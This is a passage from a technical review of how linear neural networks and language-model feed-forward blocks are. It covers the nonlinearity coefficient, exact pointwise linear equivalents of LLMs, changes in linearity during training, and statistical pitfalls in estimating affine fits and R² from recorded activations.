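Networks with a higher initial NLC tended to have a higher test error. The correlation between the error and the logarithm of the NLC was between 0.54 and 0.67 across the four groups. On every dataset, the networks with the lowest error started with an NLC between about 1 and 5, though some networks in that range failed completely. With one exception, networks that started above about 100,000 did no better than chance. The exception's NLC began near $10^{10}$ and dropped to around 10 after a first training step several orders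 of magnitude larger than the network's initial weights.

High-NLC networks could still fit their training data, and some of the fully connected ones reached almost zero training error, although this required very careful tuning of the learning rate and 64-bit arithmetic. They failed on new data, which Philipp traced to their sensitivity to small input changes. When he mixed random noise into the training images of trained networks, the error rose sharply once the noise weight passed roughly $1/\mathrm{NLC}$, or 0.1 percent at an NLC of 1,000. Mixing training inputs with their nearest test inputs gave almost the same pattern.

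Networks that are close to linear underfit tasks that require nonlinearity. On CIFAR10, a linear classifier has an error of about 60 percent, and many of the nearly linear convolutional networks had high errors even on their training data.

Philipp acknowledges that the correlations depend on which architectures he generated. The range from 1 to 5 also depends on the data, which he showed by pulling the waveform-noise inputs towards two fixed random points, leaving inputs with different labels very close together. When the clusters were tight enough, nearly linear networks underfit badly and the best initial NLC was much higher.

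An earlier paper by Philipp and Jaime Carbonell, also called *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2018), put the best range for the initial NLC at about 1 to 3. It found that test error correlated much less with the NLC after training than with the NLC before training, whereas the two correlations were similar in the 2021 thesis.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) provides evidence about training speed instead of test error. It modifies activation functions so that the slope of the network's correlation function at 1 stays below a chosen limit. Networks with 100 layers trained best with a limit of 1.5, and only somewhat more slowly with limits of 1.01 and 100. If the correlation function is also zero at zero, the slope equals NLC², so limits of 1.01 and 100 correspond to NLCs of about 1.005 and 10. By the bound above, a network at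 the lower limit starts out at least 99 percent linear in variance, so starting almost linear did little harm to training speed.

None of these experiments measured the linear share of a whole network, which Philipp thought was too hard to compute on real data. Keeping the NLC within his recommended range doesn't determine the linear share. Eight centred ReLU layers have an NLC of 4.6, which is within the range, and an $R^2$ of 0.08, while an affine map has an NLC of 1 and an $R^2$ of 1.

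### Local and global linearity

A ReLU network is affine in a small region around almost every input. Within that region, no hidden unit's pre-activation crosses zero, so each unit either always passes it through unchanged or always outputs zero. The network therefore multiplies the input by a fixed product of matrices and adds a fixed vector. Together, these affine pieces form one continuous function. This holds exactly for every ReLU network, trained or not, and implies nothing about the linear share.

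The absolute value is the simplest example. It is linear on each side of zero, but its slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero for a standard normal input, so its linear share is zero. The ten-layer centred network is affine around almost every input, but its Jacobians also cancel almost completely in the average, and its $R^2$ is 0.045. Each ReLU layer halves the ratio of the squared size of the average Jacobian to the average squared size of the Jacobians, so after ten layers the ratio is only 1/1,024.

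The NLC indicates how far from an input the local map remains useful. Philipp moved inputs in random directions until the Jacobian's prediction of the change in output was wrong by more than a factor of two. Relative to the spread of the inputs, this distance was close to $1/\mathrm{NLC}$ across his fully connected networks, especially before training. In a network with an NLC of 100, the local map is therefore useful over about a hundredth of the spread of the data. Philipp's explanation is that a steep tangent soon leaves the range of values the function takes, and it cannot be accurate beyond that point.

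A high $R^2$ means that one affine map approximates the network well across the whole input distribution, whereas local linearity only requires an affine map for each small region, and these maps can differ. Smooth activation functions such as GELU have no exactly linear pieces, but their tangents approximate them locally.

### Exact linear equivalents of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that a language model's entire computation on a given input text can be written as a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output vector, which determines its prediction for the next token. The matrices are specific to that text, so this result doesn't contradict a finding of low linearity. The method worked for several families of open models, including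 a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

The method works because each operation in these models multiplies a vector by something that depends on the input. The activation function Swish is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors, with weights computed from the text. Golden runs the model on a text, records the sigmoids, divisors and attention weights, and holds them fixed. The remaining computation is linear, provided that the model has no added bias vectors, as is the case for many open models. He then differentiates this frozen model to obtain the matrices, which he calls the detached Jacobian.

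The first version of Golden's paper reported a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop, reported an error below $10^{-13}$ in double-precision arithmetic, close to the limit of that precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

The equivalence holds only at the input for which Golden computed the matrices. Even a slightly different input changes the frozen quantities, and he states that the matrices do not reproduce the output at nearby inputs. The later version therefore describes the models as "pointwise" linear. Pointwise linearity is weaker than the local linearity of a ReLU network, whose map is exact throughout a region.

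The function $x^2$ shows how three kinds of linear map differ. Writing it as $x\cdot x$ and freezing one factor at 3 gives $3x$, which has the correct value of 9 at $x=3$ but gives 9.3 at $x=3.1$, where the true value is 9.61. The tangent at 3 has slope 6 and gives 9.6 at $x=3.1$, but multiplying its slope by the input at $x=3$ gives 18 instead of 9. For a standard normal input, the least-squares line has slope 0 and $R^2=0$, so the function has no linear component, even though freezing a factor at any input gives the exact value there.

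Golden's result is therefore compatible with a low $R^2$, because $R^2$ is computed with the same matrix for all inputs, while Golden's matrices change with every text. Reproducing a single output is also a weak requirement. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x$, the matrix $f(x)x^T/\|x\|^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $f(x)$, but it contains no information about $f$ beyond that one input and output.

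Golden's matrices contain more than this because they come from the model's own weights and the settings it used on that text. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", he decomposed the matrices of Llama 3.2 3B into singular vectors, a few of which accounted for most of the computation. The leading output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and some of the input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". This describes how the model combined the prompt's vectors once its sigmoids, divisors and attention weights were fixed, but not how the prompt determined those values, which is the nonlinear part. The matrices therefore cannot be used to predict what the model would do if a word in the prompt changed.

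## How the linear share changes during training

A network's constant, linear and nonlinear shares change as training adjusts its weights. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of training examples. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, proposed that SGD first learns a nearly linear function and then adds more complicated structure.

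Belrose and Rigg turned this hypothesis into a prediction about least-squares fits. The $R^2$ of the best affine fit should start high and fall almost steadily during training. The $R^2$ of the best quadratic fit should also fall, but start falling later.

### A test on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify MNIST digits, using batches of 64 images, and saved copies of it during training. They fitted an affine map and a quadratic function to each copy, using their MNIST mixture of one Gaussian per digit as the input distribution.

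In the first few hundred steps, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell for both the affine and quadratic fits. Between about 500 and 1,000 steps, the affine FVU began to rise sharply and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic FVU stayed nearly flat over the same period, and at the end of training the quadratic fit still explained over 95 percent of the output variance. The rise in affine FVU began after about half a pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images and ended after about four passes. Its timing may partly reflect the learning rate, which scales each step and was still increasing during the first 1,000 steps.

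Every affine function is also a quadratic one, so the affine FVU minus the quadratic FVU is the extra share of variance that the quadratic terms explain. This gap widened while the quadratic FVU barely moved, so nearly all the new nonlinearity was quadratic. Belrose and Rigg call this the "quadratic phase" of training.

The architecture partly explains the low quadratic FVU. With standard normal inputs, a quadratic explains 97 percent of the variance of a single ReLU or of a wide layer of ReLUs with random weights. Training could still have combined the hidden units so that their quadratic parts cancelled and higher degrees dominated, but it did not. The rise in the affine FVU is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the low quadratic FVU. The predicted later fall in the quadratic $R^2$ did not clearly appear.

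### The early fall in FVU

Belrose and Rigg did not expect the FVU to fall early in training. They suggest that SGD may remove random noise from the network before making it more complex. But the FVU can also fall even if the noise remains. Suppose the untrained function has variance 1, of which 0.267 is nonlinear, as for a random ReLU layer with standard normal inputs. If training adds a linear function with variance 9 that is uncorrelated with the original function, the nonlinear variance stays at 0.267 but the total variance rises to 10, so the FVU drops from 0.267 to 0.027. The quadratic FVU would drop for the same reason. On this account, the early fall is consistent with the hypothesis if the hypothesis is about what training adds to the network rather than the whole function.

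Belrose and Rigg did not see the early fall when they measured the error of the fits by KL divergence, which compares the class probabilities computed from the network's outputs with those computed from the fit's. When the two sets of outputs are close, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance, across classes, of the differences between them. It therefore depends on the absolute size of the remainder, whereas the FVU depends on the remainder's size relative to the output variance. If the output variance grows from 0.01 to 1 while the FVU falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the remainder's variance grows from 0.003 to 0.1, so the fit gets better by FVU but worse by KL divergence. An untrained network gives almost equal probabilities to all classes, so even a poor fit to its outputs can have a small KL divergence.

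### Agreement with a linear classifier

Nakkiran and colleagues had tested the hypothesis without fitting the network's outputs. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier adds up the inputs with fixed weights and picks one of two classes depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Let $F$ be the network's predicted class, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the correct one. Their measure is

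$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L),$$

where $I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's prediction gives about the correct class, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information it still gives to someone who already knows $L$.

The experiments used four two-class tasks. One separated the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, two used CIFAR10 photographs, and the fourth had 100 standard normal inputs and the label $\mathrm{sign}(w^Tx+\sin(w'^Tx))$, with $w$ and $w'$ perpendicular. Until the network became as accurate as the linear classifier, $\mu$ was close to $I(F;Y)$, so the linear classifier accounted for most of what the network had learned. After that, $\mu$ stayed level while the network kept improving, so the network retained what the linear classifier accounted for as it learned more.

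On the task of separating the first five CIFAR10 classes from the last five, $\mu$ was 80 percent of $I(F;Y)$ when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. It was 31 percent for a random classifier with the same accuracy. This comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network at that point.

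They also compared an 18-layer network with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network accounted for most of the large one's performance up to some point in training, and the deeper ones did so for longer. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

### Similar predictions do not imply a high linear share

Nakkiran and colleagues caution that a network can agree closely with a linear classifier while the boundary between its classes is very complex. Such a network can also have a low least-squares linear share. Suppose a network has one input, $x$, and picks a class by the sign of its single output. The functions $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and $x^7$ have the same sign at every input, so all four agree perfectly with a linear classifier. With a standard normal input, their linear shares are 1, 0.60, 0.24 and 0.08.

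A high linear share does not guarantee similar predictions either. For example, a network might have the two outputs $10x+(x^2-1)$ and $10x-(x^2-1)$ and pick the class with the larger one. Its linear share is 0.98, but $10x$ appears in both outputs, so the class depends only on whether $x^2$ exceeds 1. The affine fit gives $10x$ for both outputs, so the two classes tie on every input.

We therefore cannot conclude from the 2019 experiments that $R^2$ is high early in training, or from Belrose and Rigg's curves that a linear classifier would make the same predictions as the network.

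### Which statistics of the data a network uses

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) later studied the data instead of the function. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, they proposed that a network first uses simple statistics, such as the average image of each class, and later more complicated ones. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR10 and copies with the same initial weights on three artificial imitations of CIFAR10, then tested all the copies on real images.

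| Training images | Statistics they share with CIFAR10 | Steps for which test accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks | Mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a large diffusion model | A closer match to higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network learned only what it could have learned from the class means and covariances of the real photographs. Several other architectures, including a vision transformer, behaved similarly. So did a network that Refinetti and colleagues had pretrained on another dataset, which suggests that random initial weights are not the cause.

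Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images of one class until their mean and covariance matched those of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relied only on these statistics would assign the edited images to the new class. On CIFAR10, one family of networks did so for over 40 percent of the images after 1,024 steps, compared with 10 percent by chance. Later in training this share fell, often to below chance. Accuracy on random images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class also rose and then fell.

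The fall was very small on MNIST, probably because Gaussian samples already look like real digits. This limits what we can infer from Belrose and Rigg's curves, which come only from MNIST. On data where higher-order statistics matter more, a quadratic might be a much worse fit for a trained network.

A model can learn to use more complicated statistics of its inputs without computing a more complicated function. Refinetti and colleagues show this with a perceptron, a single unit that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its inputs. On an artificial two-class problem, its weights first pointed along the difference between the class means, then changed direction to account for the covariances, and finally for fourth-order statistics. Throughout training, the boundary between the classes was a straight line and a linear fit to the weighted sum had an $R^2$ of 1.

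Belrose, Pope and colleagues motivate their hypothesis by expanding the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error that training minimises, around the mean input $m$. With one input, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]=\mathcal{L}(m)+\tfrac12\mathcal{L}''(m)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-m)^2]+\tfrac16\mathcal{L}'''(m)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-m)^3]+\cdots$$

The coefficients shrink quickly, so the mean and variance should matter first. But the loss is a curved function of the network's output, so even if the output is affine in $x$, $\mathcal{L}''$ is generally not zero and the average loss depends on the variance. Sensitivity to covariance therefore doesn't prove that a network has a quadratic component.

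### Why simple structure might come first

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) analyses target functions that depend on only a few of $d$ independent Gaussian inputs. It defines a target's "leap" as the largest number of new inputs a learner must add at once when it builds up the target term by term. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3, while the sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1 because each term adds only one new input.

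They conjecture that training time grows roughly as $d$ to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, this means about a million steps for the product and ten thousand for the sum, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under additional assumptions about how SGD runs. A linear term in the target thus makes higher-order terms easier to learn, but some targets have no linear term for the network to learn first.

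The cause could also lie in the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how AI systems develop during training, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first. In natural data, or in the data people choose to collect, frequent patterns may tend to be ones that low-order statistics can describe. The same curves would then appear even if networks had no preference for simple functions.

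### The NLC before and after training

Philipp compared the NLC of his networks before and after training and found that it mostly went down. For Gaussian inputs, a lower NLC means a lower average Hermite degree, so his results at first seem to contradict the hypothesis.

Philipp studied networks of many different depths, and an untrained deep network can be far from linear, like the one with ten centred ReLU layers in the previous section. Its nonlinearity can therefore fall much further during training than that of a network with a single hidden layer. Philipp also compared only the beginning and end of training, so his results are compatible with an early fall in nonlinearity followed by a smaller rise.

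The initial NLC still predicted the final one. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line with a slope below 1, so training narrowed the differences between networks but did not remove them. When Philipp trained networks to minimise their training error, those with a very high NLC ended with almost the same NLC, while those with a low NLC tended to become more linear. Most high-NLC networks could train only with tiny changes to their weights, which helps to explain why their functions remained broadly similar. He suggests that these networks memorised the training examples.

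Before training, the product of the layers' NLCs was a good estimate of the whole network's NLC for most ordinary fully connected designs. After training, the product was only weakly related to the true value, so measurements of single layers are a poor guide to how nonlinear a whole trained network is.

Some measures of nonlinearity fall during training, but *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) reports that its own measure rose and was generally higher in the top layers of networks trained on harder tasks.

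### Language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace the $R^2$ of a language model's feed-forward blocks over training. Whipp and Balogh fitted affine maps only to fully trained models. Whipp found that a block's linearity differs between models of the same size with the same activation function, and concludes that it is learned, but he did not measure the blocks before training. The change over training could be measured on the Pythia models, because the research group EleutherAI has released checkpoints from throughout their training.

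The closest measurement comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They collected the residual-stream vectors before and after each layer, centred them and put them in the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. After they rescale both matrices, their linearity score is equivalent to

$$1-\min_A\frac{\|XA-Y\|^2}{\|Y\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared entries. This is the $R^2$ of an affine fit, scored on the same tokens used for fitting. Averaged over layers, it gradually fell during pretraining in every model they examined.

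The fall fits the hypothesis but does not show that the blocks became more nonlinear. The score includes the residual stream, so it also falls if the layers' outputs grow relative to the stream. Suppose an affine map explains half the variance of a layer's output, and the output is uncorrelated with the stream. If the output's variance grows from 1 to 5 percent of the stream's, the score falls from 0.995 to 0.976, even though the layer's own $R^2$ is still 0.5. Information that attention brings in from other tokens also counts as nonlinearity in this score.

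Razzhigaev and colleagues found the opposite trend in fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. Linearity rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.382. These figures were computed without the residual stream, so they are not directly comparable with the pretraining results.

They also pretrained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of neighbouring layers to point in similar directions. The layers' own contributions became less linear, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The linear share therefore depends on the training objective as well as the length of training.

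Studies of what language models predict give clearer evidence of increasing complexity. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints. The models' predictions first followed the frequency of individual words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers stop improving on interactions among few tokens while still learning interactions among many.

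This order doesn't determine how linear the feed-forward blocks are at each stage. Predicting the next token from the current one alone is among the simplest things a language model learns, and it amounts to a table with one row per token. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but an affine map with 768 inputs can match arbitrary outputs for at most 769 of them. A block that stores a large part of such a table may therefore need its nonlinearity from the start of training.

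## Estimating the split from recorded activations

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of inputs that reach a feed-forward block inside a language model, so researchers estimate the affine fit from inputs and outputs recorded while the model processes text. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* warns about measures that need the full input covariance matrix, because computing the matrix takes a lot of computation and it is unclear how the errors in its entries combine. The computation is modest for a block with 768 inputs, whose covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. The errors can be serious, depending on how many tokens the researcher records and how the computer solves for the fit.

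### The procedure

Balogh and Whipp both fitted affine maps in roughly this way:

1. Run the unmodified model on text. For each token, record the vector $x$ that enters the block, after layer normalisation, and the vector $y$ that leaves it, before the model adds it to the residual stream.
2. Set aside a continuous stretch of the text for testing. Neighbouring tokens have similar vectors, so a random selection would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.
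3. Compute the mean input $\bar x$ and mean output $\bar y$ over the $n$ training tokens. Subtract them, and put the centred vectors in the rows of two matrices, $X_c$ and $Y_c$.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition $X_c=USV^T$, with singular values $s_j$, and set
$$W=V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}\right)U^TY_c,\qquad b=\bar y-\bar xW.$$
5. On the held-out tokens, compute the average squared output size $M$, the mean output $\mu$, and the average squared error $E$ of the prediction $xW+b$. Then
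$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{M},\qquad \mathrm{NAR}=\frac{E}{M},\qquad \mathrm{LAR}=1-\mathrm{CAR}-\mathrm{NAR}.$$

Inputs are rows here, so $W$ is the transpose of the earlier matrix $A$. The formula in step 4 comes from Balogh, who fitted it to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with $\lambda=0.01$ and tested the result on later tokens. Whipp used exact least squares without the penalty $\lambda$ on 15,000 to 30,000 tokens per block and held out the last 20 percent. Step 5 also computes the three shares, and this requires only two averages beyond the squared error.

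The penalty $\lambda$ makes this a ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero. With $\lambda=0$, the factor for each input direction would be $1/s_j$, which becomes very large when the inputs barely vary in that direction. With 10,000 tokens, setting $\lambda=0.01$ keeps the arithmetic stable and otherwise barely changes the fit. It halves the coefficients along a direction whose variance is $10^{-6}$, but reduces them by only 0.01 percent where the variance is 0.01. A direction with no variance, such as the one GPT-2's layer normalisation creates, gets a coefficient of zero.

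### Too few tokens

Overfitting makes $R^2$ too high on the training tokens and too low on new ones. Let $\rho^2$ be the true $R^2$, which an unlimited sample would give, and $p$ the number of inputs. Then, approximately,

$$R^2_{\text{train}}\approx\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac pn,\qquad R^2_{\text{held-out}}\approx\rho^2-(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

The first formula holds because $p$ free coefficients can absorb a fraction $p/n$ of whatever the true line misses. For the second, suppose each output is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X$ hold the training inputs in its rows. The error in the fitted coefficients then has covariance $\sigma^2(X^TX)^{-1}$. For Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(X^TX)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. The extra squared error on a new input is therefore

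$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{n-p-1}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n-p-1}.$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives this short proof. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) reaches the same total by adding two terms. The input covariance cancels, so correlated inputs are no worse than independent ones.

As an illustration, take a block with 2,048 inputs and a true $R^2$ of 0.20.

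| Training tokens | $R^2$ on training tokens | $R^2$ on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.61 | −0.64 |
| 12,000 | 0.34 | 0.035 |
| 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 200,000 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

With 12,000 tokens, one score is nearly ten times the other, and neither is close to 0.20. Both errors are proportional to $1-\rho^2$, so they are much smaller for a nearly linear block. If the true $R^2$ were 0.95, the two scores from the same 12,000 tokens would be 0.96 and 0.94.

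The example also shows why step 5 finds LAR by subtraction. If the mean output is zero, the fitted linear part has a share of about 0.365 when measured directly on held-out tokens, because it contains the true 0.20 plus 0.165 of estimation error. The remainder has a share of 0.965, so the two add up to 1.33. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, explains that least squares makes predictions and errors orthogonal only on the data used for the fit, and that a ridge penalty breaks the orthogonality even on that data. Subtraction forces the shares to sum to one, but LAR is negative when the fit predicts worse than the mean.

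If the formulas hold, a standard correction called the adjusted $R^2$ recovers the true value from the training score:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2_{\text{train}})\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

In the example, it turns 0.34 back into 0.20. The held-out score is still the right one for judging a particular fitted map, because it includes the effect of that map's estimation error.

A larger ridge penalty reduces the estimation error. Tipton gives a rule for choosing it in advance, $\lambda=p(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$, for inputs scaled to variance 1 and true coefficients that are random and equally likely to point in any direction. In the example, the rule gives 8,192, far more than numerical stability requires. With uncorrelated inputs, this penalty would raise the held-out $R^2$ from 0.035 to about 0.11, still well short of 0.20. Collecting more tokens is more reliable, and it is easy when the researcher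 has the model.

### When the formulas fail

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, independent training rows and noise that is independent of the input. The input determines a network's remainder, so the remainder does not meet the last assumption. In Rosset and Tibshirani's terms, a deterministic network has no variance from noise, and all of the error is bias from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear one. They prove that this bias, too, is at least as large on new inputs as on the training inputs, but they have no general formula for it.

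The formula for independent noise underestimates the error of the fit when the remainder is larger for unusual inputs. For $f(x)=x^2$ with a single standard normal input, the squared error of the fitted slope in large samples is five times what independent noise of the same variance would cause. With 2,048 independent normal input coordinates and an output of $x_1^2$, the total extra error is only 0.2 percent above the formula. An input far from the mean in one coordinate is still at an ordinary distance from it overall, so it has little extra influence on the fit. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for high-dimensional Gaussian inputs.

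Outliers in real activations are a greater concern. The leverage of a training row measures how strongly its own output pulls the fit towards it. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to $p+1$. If a row has error $e$ in the full fit and leverage $h$, leaving it out of the fit would change its error to $e/(1-h)$. A few rows with leverage near 1 can therefore greatly raise the average left-out error. In Tipton's examples with 100 rows and 10 inputs, skewed inputs raised the penalty for estimation error by about a third on average, and inputs that were both skewed and strongly correlated raised it by about 80 percent. Raising the penalty by 80 percent in the 2,048-input example would lower the held-out $R^2$ from 0.035 to −0.10. Rosset and Tibshirani also found extra error well above the formula's value in simulations with correlated, long-tailed inputs.

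Tokens from the same passage are also not independent, so 12,000 of them carry less information than 12,000 independent ones would. One can check whether the training set is large enough by doubling the number of tokens and seeing whether the held-out score rises.

### Fits that have not finished training

Fitting the matrix by gradient descent, as many researchers would, can greatly underestimate the linear part. Whipp shows that on GPT-2's second feed-forward block, a linear layer trained for 3,000 gradient steps had an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution had an $R^2$ of 0.95. Judging by the trained layer, one would conclude that 75 percent of the variance was nonlinear, when the true figure was about 5 percent.

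Whipp traces the failure to the condition number of the input covariance matrix, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. It was about $3\times10^7$ for this block, so the inputs had 30 million times as much variance in one direction as in another. In plain gradient descent, the direction with the most variance limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot there. At a typical safe step size, the fraction of the remaining error that each step removes along a direction is that direction's variance divided by the largest variance. After 3,000 steps, the fit is 95 percent complete along a direction with a thousandth of the largest variance, but only 0.01 percent complete along one with a 30-millionth.

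The layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge, roughly 15 times as many. That is still far fewer than 30 million, presumably because the directions with the least variance contribute little to the output. One output coordinate also had about 100 times the variance of the median coordinate, so the pooled score depends heavily on a single column of the fitted matrix $W$. More training data would not have helped, because the problem was the optimiser.

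An exact solver can run into a milder version of the same problem. Balogh reports condition numbers of $10^7$ to $10^8$ as typical of transformer activations. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it can lose the smallest eigenvalues of such a covariance matrix. The singular values of the centred data are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so a condition number of $3\times10^7$ for the covariance becomes about 5,500 for the data. The procedure therefore decomposes the data matrix instead of forming the covariance, and double precision gives further protection.

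### How much the estimate varies

The exact solution always gives the same answer on the same data. Whipp's trained alternatives also varied little between random seeds, usually by 0.001 or less in $R^2$. He points out that this shows only that the optimiser is reproducible, because every run used the same recorded tokens and the same held-out portion.

To measure how much the scores depend on the data, he split the recorded text into five continuous parts and held out each in turn. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.024 over 36 blocks from three models, and the largest was 0.062. Scores varied least for blocks with a high $R^2$.

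GPT-2's block 10 (counting from zero) had the largest spread. Whipp reports three estimates for this block, which are 0.67 from a survey using 15,000 tokens, 0.74 from a run with about 30,000, and 0.434 as the average of the five-fold check. He attributes the difference between the first two to sampling of the activations. This is plausible, since by the formulas above, doubling the tokens would raise the held-out score by only about 0.01. He does not explain the third value, and the training fraction cannot be the reason, because both methods train on four fifths of the tokens. The gap between 0.67 and 0.434 is nearly four times the reported spread, so for this block the spread greatly understates how much the estimate can change with the procedure. Small differences between such blocks are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking them.

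### Which outputs the score describes

The pooled $R^2$ is an average over output coordinates, weighted by variance. Write $v_j$ for the variance of output $j$ and define its own score as

$$R^2_j=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_j(x)-\hat f_j(x))^2\big]}{v_j},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R^2=\frac{\sum_jv_jR^2_j}{\sum_jv_j},$$

where $\hat f_j$ is the fitted value. Suppose one output is exactly linear with variance 10,000, and 99 others have variance 1 and a per-output $R^2$ of 0.2. The pooled score is

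$$\frac{10{,}000+99\times0.2}{10{,}000+99}\approx0.99,$$

although the fit misses most of the variation in 99 of the 100 outputs. The median per-output $R^2$ is 0.2. GPT-2 contains a block much like this, with a pooled score of 0.996 and a median of 0.16.

Users may not notice which of these scores their software computes. According to the reference page *sklearn.metrics.r2 score*, the $R^2$ function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, takes a plain average over outputs by default and can weight them by variance instead. For the toy block, the default would return 0.21 and variance weighting would return 0.99.

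The per-output score also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of output coordinates. If two uncorrelated outputs have equal variance and scores of 1 and 0, their sum and difference both score 0.5. The pooled score is 0.5 in both coordinate systems. Both scores are valid, but a high pooled score with a low median per-output score means that a few high-variance outputs account for the high pooled score.

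Whipp adds a third measure, the effective rank, to count how many output directions the linear part uses. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For each $k$, he finds the best-fitting map of rank $k$, and the effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which this map reaches 90 percent of the full map's $R^2$. Given the exact least-squares fit, the best rank-$k$ map can be found without refitting, by keeping only the $k$ directions in which the fitted outputs vary most.

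The toy block has an effective rank of 1 because its one large output accounts for almost all the explained variance. Rescaling every output to variance 1 raises the effective rank to 90 if the fitted outputs are uncorrelated. The effective rank is therefore as sensitive to output scale as the pooled score. Whipp did not use the singular values of the fitted matrix because the scale of the outlier coordinates dominated them. A matrix can also have very large entries along input directions that hardly vary, and these entries have little effect on the block's outputs.

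### Different quantities called $R^2$

Small changes to the fit or the formula can change the score more than any of the sampling errors above. The table applies five versions of the score to ReLU with a standard normal input.

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Affine fit, error divided by output variance | 0.73 |
| Affine fit, error divided by average squared output | 0.82 |
| No intercept, error divided by output variance | 0.27 |
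| No intercept, error divided by average squared output | 0.50 |
| Affine fit to $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, error divided by output variance | 0.96 |

The first row is $R^2$ as defined throughout. The second omits the centring in the denominator, so it equals $\mathrm{CAR}+\mathrm{LAR}$, which includes the constant part. A block with a large constant output can therefore look linear even if its variation is entirely nonlinear. The third row forces the line through the origin, so the missing constant stays in the residual and is counted as nonlinearity. The fourth row makes both changes, which partly offset each other, and it equals LAR because this input has mean zero.

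A score labelled "explained variance" may also differ from $R^2$, because it ignores a constant error. According to scikit-learn, the two agree only when the errors average zero. For the line without an intercept, explained variance would be 0.73, while $R^2$ is 0.27.

The last row includes the residual stream, which can raise the score without making the block any more linear, as described in the first section. Razzhigaev and colleagues report scores close to 0.99 with the stream included and much lower ones after subtracting it. They suggest this is partly because the layers' outputs are small. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for studying models that process both text and images, applies the same centred score separately to text and image tokens, and also has a version without the residual stream.

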